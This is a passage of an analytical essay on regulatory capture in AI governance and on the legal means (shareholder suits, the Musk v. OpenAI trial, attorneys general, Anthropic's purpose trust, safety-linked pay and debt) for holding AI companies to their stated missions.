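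The definition is also very broad. If a company breaks copyright law to train a model, the study counts this as a mechanism of capture even if no regulator has changed its mind. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its effects, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the counts can't support that conclusion.

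A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related requests from federal agencies and used an AI model to extract the sources the comments cited.

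Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites. About half of their comments cited their own organization's work, but self-citation was common among the other groups too. Thirty-eight commenters of various kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

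Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But counting citations can't detect whether companies withhold information, which was the tactic that worried Wei's experts. A lab can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anyone, and the agency may still have to rely on that description. Companies can also save their best arguments for private meetings. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule.

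All three studies examine attempts at influence, but none makes the comparison needed to prove capture, between what regulators decided and what they would have decided without that influence.

### The committee behind Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate and secure, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, run JTC 21, the committee that drafts them. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The committee's wording on how to test a hiring system for bias can therefore determine what the law requires in practice.

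In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Drafting standards takes years of meetings. A large company can pay an engineer to attend them, while a small charity usually can't.

The 55% figure shows that industry has an advantage but not that it has captured the process, because companies often want different things. A hospital supplier that builds on someone else's model, for example, may favor strict rules for the model's developer. National standards bodies also cast the formal votes, and the Commission can reject a weak standard.

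One of Wei's European interviewees suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies. The European standards were due in April 2025 but were late. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Companies benefit from such a delay whether or not they caused it, so we can't infer from the delay who was responsible.

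A separate code of practice covers frontier models. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from industry and others. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. But Meta refused to sign it in 2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic did. Meta would have had less reason to refuse if the companies had made the code harmless to themselves.

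The committee that writes the AI Act's standards also has some power. Its members draft rules that affect hundreds of millions of people, who did not elect them and mostly don't know they exist. Replacing every corporate member with an academic would reduce the risk of capture but wouldn't give the public any more say.

### Industry forums

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes advice on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It is an industry body and doesn't claim to be independent, so companies can't capture it in the usual sense. But governments may mistake its advice for neutral expertise. One of Wei's interviewees called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer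 to it.

A forum can still help its members share safety information. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that competitors who do this directly may break antitrust law, so they need a go-between. Governments could insist that people from outside the industry see what the companies share.

The Partnership on AI was meant to include those outsiders. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016, and civil society groups and universities joined them. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the attitudes of its corporate members. By that account, the critics were members but had no influence, which Selznick called formal co-optation. Other civil society groups stayed, so Access Now's experience may not have been typical, but the partnership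 could not make a company follow its advice.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Governments fund them, so unlike METR, they don't have to find donors without ties to the labs. But they need the labs' permission to test unreleased models, and they recruit from the same small group of experts. Early leaders of the British institute included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

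In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that hopes to modernize its services with a lab's products has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

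The British institute kept studying how to control advanced AI. That July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon among the partners. Their support paid for useful research, but it also gave a role in the institute's work to two companies with a stake in its judgments.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security". The center still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with the companies. It also became the industry's main contact in government and took on the task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Officials may find it harder to criticize American companies that they also have to defend abroad.

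Many companies liked the new policy, but that doesn't prove they had captured the institute. An elected administration had openly promised lighter regulation, and in October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had joined dozens of other organizations in asking Congress to make the original institute permanent.

The institute could test models and give advice, but it couldn't block a release. Olney would have said, cynically, that the companies supported it because it reassured the public at little risk to them. They may also have sincerely wanted the government to understand their models. Their response to a proposal to let the institute block releases would help distinguish the two motives.

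### The White House accord

The Trump administration has since sought further commitments from the companies, signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Reuters, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

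The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what a company has to do to pass. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as banks hired the credit rating agencies.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious scheme and discusses this problem. Governments would set goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to sell oversight to AI companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might help its customers cheat. They propose that the government supervise the regulators, since five or ten regulators are easier to watch than a thousand AI companies, and add that this supervision would need robust funding.

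Ball proposes a similar system in which companies could volunteer for certification by government-approved private bodies. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This gives companies a strong reason to join, but it also makes a captured certifier more harmful. If a certifier passed an unsafe lab, people harmed by such misuse could lose the right to sue the lab as well as the benefit of a proper inspection.

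The accord does not go that far, and a voluntary audit is better than none. The audit's value will depend on whether a company can dismiss an auditor who finds a serious problem, and whether anyone outside the company will hear about it.

### Money for elections

Few of the experts interviewed for Wei's study in early 2024 ranked political donations highly. Political spending on AI has grown a great deal since then. Birhane and colleagues put Musk's contributions to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election at $250 million.

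In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wants a single national policy on AI instead of what it sees as a patchwork of strict state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

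In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. The donation was a response to an opposing campaign that an OpenAI co-founder was funding, and both campaigns sought to influence the laws that would govern the two companies.

Both campaigns depend on AI money, so a candidate with a view that neither side likes, such as breaking up the labs, can't expect help from either. Anthropic's defenders can say that it would be foolish to let the other side spend $100 million unopposed, and that the company was paying for more oversight of itself. But lawmakers who owe their seats partly to Anthropic may find it awkward to investigate the company later, even if they won by promising to regulate AI.

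### Do safety rules protect the large labs?

Critics of AI regulation often use Stigler's argument against safety advocates. They argue that if established companies like rules that keep newcomers out, those companies have a reason to exaggerate the danger. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

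A safety rule can favor large companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose complying with a new law costs any developer $5 million a year. For Anthropic, that is about 0.015% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. For a startup with $10 million in revenue, it is half. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about existing safety rules, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine works than small ones can, and many smaller banks closed after the 2010 financial reforms. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

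Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, wants legislators to write far fewer laws aimed at particular technologies. He argues that the largest companies are organized well enough to shape any such law, while the people it burdens are too scattered to resist. He adds that lawmakers can't predict how the technology will develop. He would rely mainly on general laws against fraud and injury, which courts can apply to AI as cases arise.

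This approach gives companies no special AI agency to capture. It works best for harms small enough for courts to deal with afterward. A lawsuit does little good if a model has helped someone start a pandemic, and no lab could pay the damages.

Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, applies only to developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball warns that a threshold based on the model alone will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, a problem that a revenue threshold largely avoids. A law is hard to describe as a barrier to startups when most of it doesn't apply to them, although it could still discourage a company from growing past the threshold.

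Wei's interviews also provide evidence against Stigler's version of capture. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One said worries about such barriers made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The cost of chips already keeps most newcomers out of the frontier, so the labs have little need for a regulator's help. Protectionism is more plausible in rules for open-weight models, because free models do take customers from the large labs.

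Companies that oppose regulation can also gain by accusing their rivals of capturing regulators. The name for this tactic comes from *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People who distrust big companies are especially likely to worry about captured regulators, so the accusation can persuade them to oppose rules that would restrain those same companies. Carpenter and Moss similarly complain that casual claims of capture often come with calls to abolish a regulator instead of repairing it.

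The worry about the state's own power is harder to answer. An agency that licenses frontier models could refuse a license to a lab because it had criticized the president or declined a military contract. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this plausible. Ball prefers several competing private overseers partly because of the political risks of a single central regulator.

The government punished Anthropic under existing laws, without any licensing law. A safety law with published criteria, reasons for every refusal and a quick appeal to the courts could leave officials with less discretion to punish a lab than they have now, while a law that let a minister ban any model he considered dangerous would give them more.

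## Who can hold an organization to its purpose

Until legislators pass a safety law, holding an AI company to its stated purpose falls mostly to the few people who can already sue it. Most of them have other reasons to sue or to keep quiet.

### Shareholders

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or as a group, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the other interests they must weigh. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Delaware sets no minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company (Open Casebook), so in this respect the directors of a public benefit corporation are harder to sue.

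In May 2026, when Anthropic was still private and valued at $965 billion, 2% of its shares would have cost about $19 billion. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or one 750,000th of the company. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could now bring a case together, even though their shares give them almost no say in who sits on the board. OpenAI isn't listed yet, so at its June valuation of $852 billion, critics would together need about $17 billion of its stock to bring a case.

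Winning a lawsuit is much harder than getting it into court. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a judge must accept their decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. If testers warned that a new model might help someone attack a power grid and the board released it anyway, the directors would only have to show that they had read the warning, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

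Shareholders would do better to look for a conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock doesn't normally count as one, so the founders' billions in stock wouldn't disqualify them. A director's stake in a supplier might be a conflict, at least for decisions about that supplier, so D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras matter.

Shareholders who won a lawsuit might still get little from it. Unless directors have a conflict of interest, the law doesn't treat their failure to balance competing interests as bad faith or disloyalty, so a company can excuse them from paying damages for it. The court could still order the board to change its decision, but that would help little if a dangerous model had already been stolen or copied.

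People harmed by a model can't enforce the company's purpose, because under the statute that purpose doesn't give directors any duty to them. A hospital whose computers were attacked with the model's help could still sue for its own losses under ordinary law. It couldn't buy $2 million of stock afterward and sue on the company's behalf over the decision to release the model, because Delaware generally requires shareholders who bring such suits to have owned stock when the decision was made.

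Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubt that these rules can stop directors who choose to sacrifice the public to shareholders. But a company can make the rules stricter for itself. It must already report to its shareholders every two years on its public-benefit goals and how well it met them. Its certificate of incorporation can require it to publish that report and have an outsider check it. The certificate can also define failing to balance the interests as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages.

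*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. The requirement would cover even companies whose founders never wanted such a committee. But courts would probably defer to the committee as they do to other directors, unless the law also set a stricter standard and specified who could sue.

### Musk v. OpenAI

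A charity has no shareholders, but a large donor can sometimes take it to court. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued it in California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August.

Musk's main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI broke it by turning itself into a business. A gift to a charity can create such a trust only if it is given for a specific purpose, rather than for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given the money on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers said he had given it without conditions.

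In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went on. She thought it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but she offered a quick trial because the public had so much at stake. She indicated that fairness favored Musk if there was a trust (Fortune, 2025).

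OpenAI then argued that a donor had no right to bring such a case, especially a donor who had given through funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in the trust to do so too. A later court applied this rule to a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA and complained that the university hadn't hired anyone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk was in a similar position.

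The ruling also quotes Brockman's private notes from November 2017, written after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him". The notes are good evidence that Musk wasn't told everything, but weaker evidence of a settled plan, since OpenAI created its for-profit arm only in 2019 and Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018.

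The trial began on April 27, 2026. Only three of Musk's many claims went to the jury: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit business dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said he was trying to hurt a competitor. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* notes that he had also led a group of investors that tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97 billion in 2025. That bid is hard to reconcile with his view that AGI belongs in a charity.

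On May 18 the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two over unjust enrichment, starting from when he knew, or should have known, what OpenAI had done. He filed the federal case on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was too late if that was before August 5, 2021. He said the breach wasn't complete, or he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). OpenAI pointed to the for-profit arm it had announced in 2019. It didn't help Musk that he had publicly written in September 2020, eleven months before the cutoff, that OpenAI was "essentially captured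 by Microsoft".

The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding at once. The verdict didn't settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it. The jurors also didn't decide the merits of the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). They weren't asked about fraud. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were left for a later phase of the case.

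Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reported. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when someone learned something is a question of fact (Fortune, 2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The jury's advisory role might help his appeal. Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Even if Musk won the appeal on timing, he would still have to prove that OpenAI broke a trust.

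The time limit is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to sue over mission drift. If a donor sues at the first worrying sign, there may be no breach yet, but by the time the change is obvious, the time limit may have been running for years. Few donors could afford such a case anyway, and the donor who brought this one owned a rival.

Yet the suit forced OpenAI to reveal a good deal about itself. Its safety committee's requests for delays came out at the trial, and the judge's January ruling shows that investors in the 2019 company could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest. If investors' combined cap had still been near $250 billion in 2025, the nonprofit would have gained more under the old arrangement than from its 26% stake once the company was worth more than about $340 billion. The combined cap was probably higher by then, because later investors had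 their own caps, and the ruling confirms reports that Microsoft's rose 20% a year.

### State attorneys general

An attorney general can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its purpose or let its property go to private owners, and doesn't need to be a donor or part owner to do so. A judge can then block a sale, remove directors or order them to return what was taken.

In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California preserved the OpenAI Foundation's right to choose the company's directors and obtained the special rule on safety decisions, far more than any shareholder or donor has achieved. They had leverage without having to prove anything against OpenAI. The company wanted to move a charity's control of a very valuable business into a new structure, and investors would have been wary of putting in billions with a state lawsuit pending.

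The two attorneys general probably had the most leverage just before the restructuring. They now have to notice breaches of an agreement with OpenAI, a very secretive company that will supply much of the information they need. Both are elected, so their successors may care less about the agreement or owe something to the AI companies' political groups. The attorneys general also negotiated the terms in private, and the people they acted for, all of humanity in Delaware's view, had no vote on the result.

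Anthropic never had charitable assets for a state to protect, because investors paid for the company and own its profits. Delaware's rule on shareholdings applies to "any action" to enforce the balancing duty, with no exception for public officials, so an attorney general apparently can't sue just because Anthropic has neglected the long-term benefit of humanity. A state can still sue Anthropic for breaking other laws, such as those against deceiving customers. If the founders give their shares to charities as they have pledged, attorneys general will be able to protect those gifts but won't gain any power over what Anthropic builds.

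### The trustees of a purpose trust

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to do part of what a charity's board would do, and someone has to be able to hold the trustees to their duties too. In an ordinary private trust, the beneficiaries can do this. If a parent leaves a house in trust for two children, for example, the children can sue a trustee who lets it fall down. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so the person who creates it names someone to enforce it, and a court appoints an enforcer if nobody is named.

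*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company's trust agreement allows suits by the company itself and by shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but presumably wouldn't sue trustees who let it make money unsafely. Shareholders such as Amazon and Google would have little reason to sue if the trustees chose directors who approved every profitable release.

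The company is not a much better enforcer. Its board would normally decide whether to sue, and once the trust has filled all four of its seats, the trustees will have chosen most of the directors. The founders could press for a suit, but they would have little reason to if the trustees were too lenient with the founders' own management. Together with the kill switch, these rules make it riskier for trustees to be cautious than to be careless.

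Anthropic could correct this by giving someone who owns no shares, such as a retired judge or a public body, the right to sue, enough money to do so, and access to what the trustees see. They might sue too often, or eventually become another insider. But at least one party with the power to act would want the trustees to take safety seriously.

### Pay and debt tied to the mission

A company can also make it expensive for employees and investors to abandon the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses shares that employees receive only if the company meets its safety goals, usually after three years. These shares are meant to change what staff want before they pressure the board.

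Suppose an engineer's company can either test a new model for another year or release it now. Testing keeps the share price at $100 and gives the company a 90% chance of meeting its safety goals. Releasing the model now raises the price to $130 but cuts the chance to 40%. The table shows the expected value of her shares.

| What she owns | If the company tests | If it releases now |
|---|---|---|
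| 1,400 ordinary shares | $140,000 | $182,000 |
| 500 ordinary shares, plus 1,000 if the safety goals are met | $140,000 | $117,000 |

With ordinary shares she gains $42,000 from an early release, but with safety-linked shares she loses $23,000. The safety-linked shares no longer discourage an early release if it would push the price above about $156, because the higher price would then outweigh the shares she might not get. AI companies' values often rise by more than that, as OpenAI's did in the year before its staff sold shares in February 2024.

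The chapter also points out that nobody has a reliable measure of AI safety, so whoever decides whether the company met its goals controls everyone's pay. A board that has already drifted could set easy goals, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Employees would also have a reason to hide accidents, since reporting one could cost each of them tens of thousands of dollars.

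Timing is also a problem. A company can find out within three years that its model is biased, but a researcher's work might contribute to a disaster twenty years later, long after she has sold her shares. Few people would take a job that made them wait that long to be paid. This objection is much weaker if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away.

Debt could put similar pressure on shareholders. With a "corporate social responsibility bond", the company doesn't have to repay the loan if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If the loan would turn into a quarter of the company, abandoning the mission would have to raise the company's value by more than a third before existing shareholders gained anything, ignoring the cancelled debt. The company could also use the borrowed money to pay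 employees and suppliers in cash, so that fewer of them would own shares. Someone still has to decide when a company has abandoned its mission, and three weeks of trial in Musk's case didn't settle that question.

The chapter's main objection to such debt is that too few investors would buy it. A private startup depends on wealthy people and large funds, most of whom want a normal return. It can't easily sell bonds to the many ordinary savers who might accept less for safety's sake. Anthropic is now a public company, so it can reach those savers. But it has just raised $81 billion by selling ordinary shares, so it has little need to borrow on terms that would penalize it for changing its mind.
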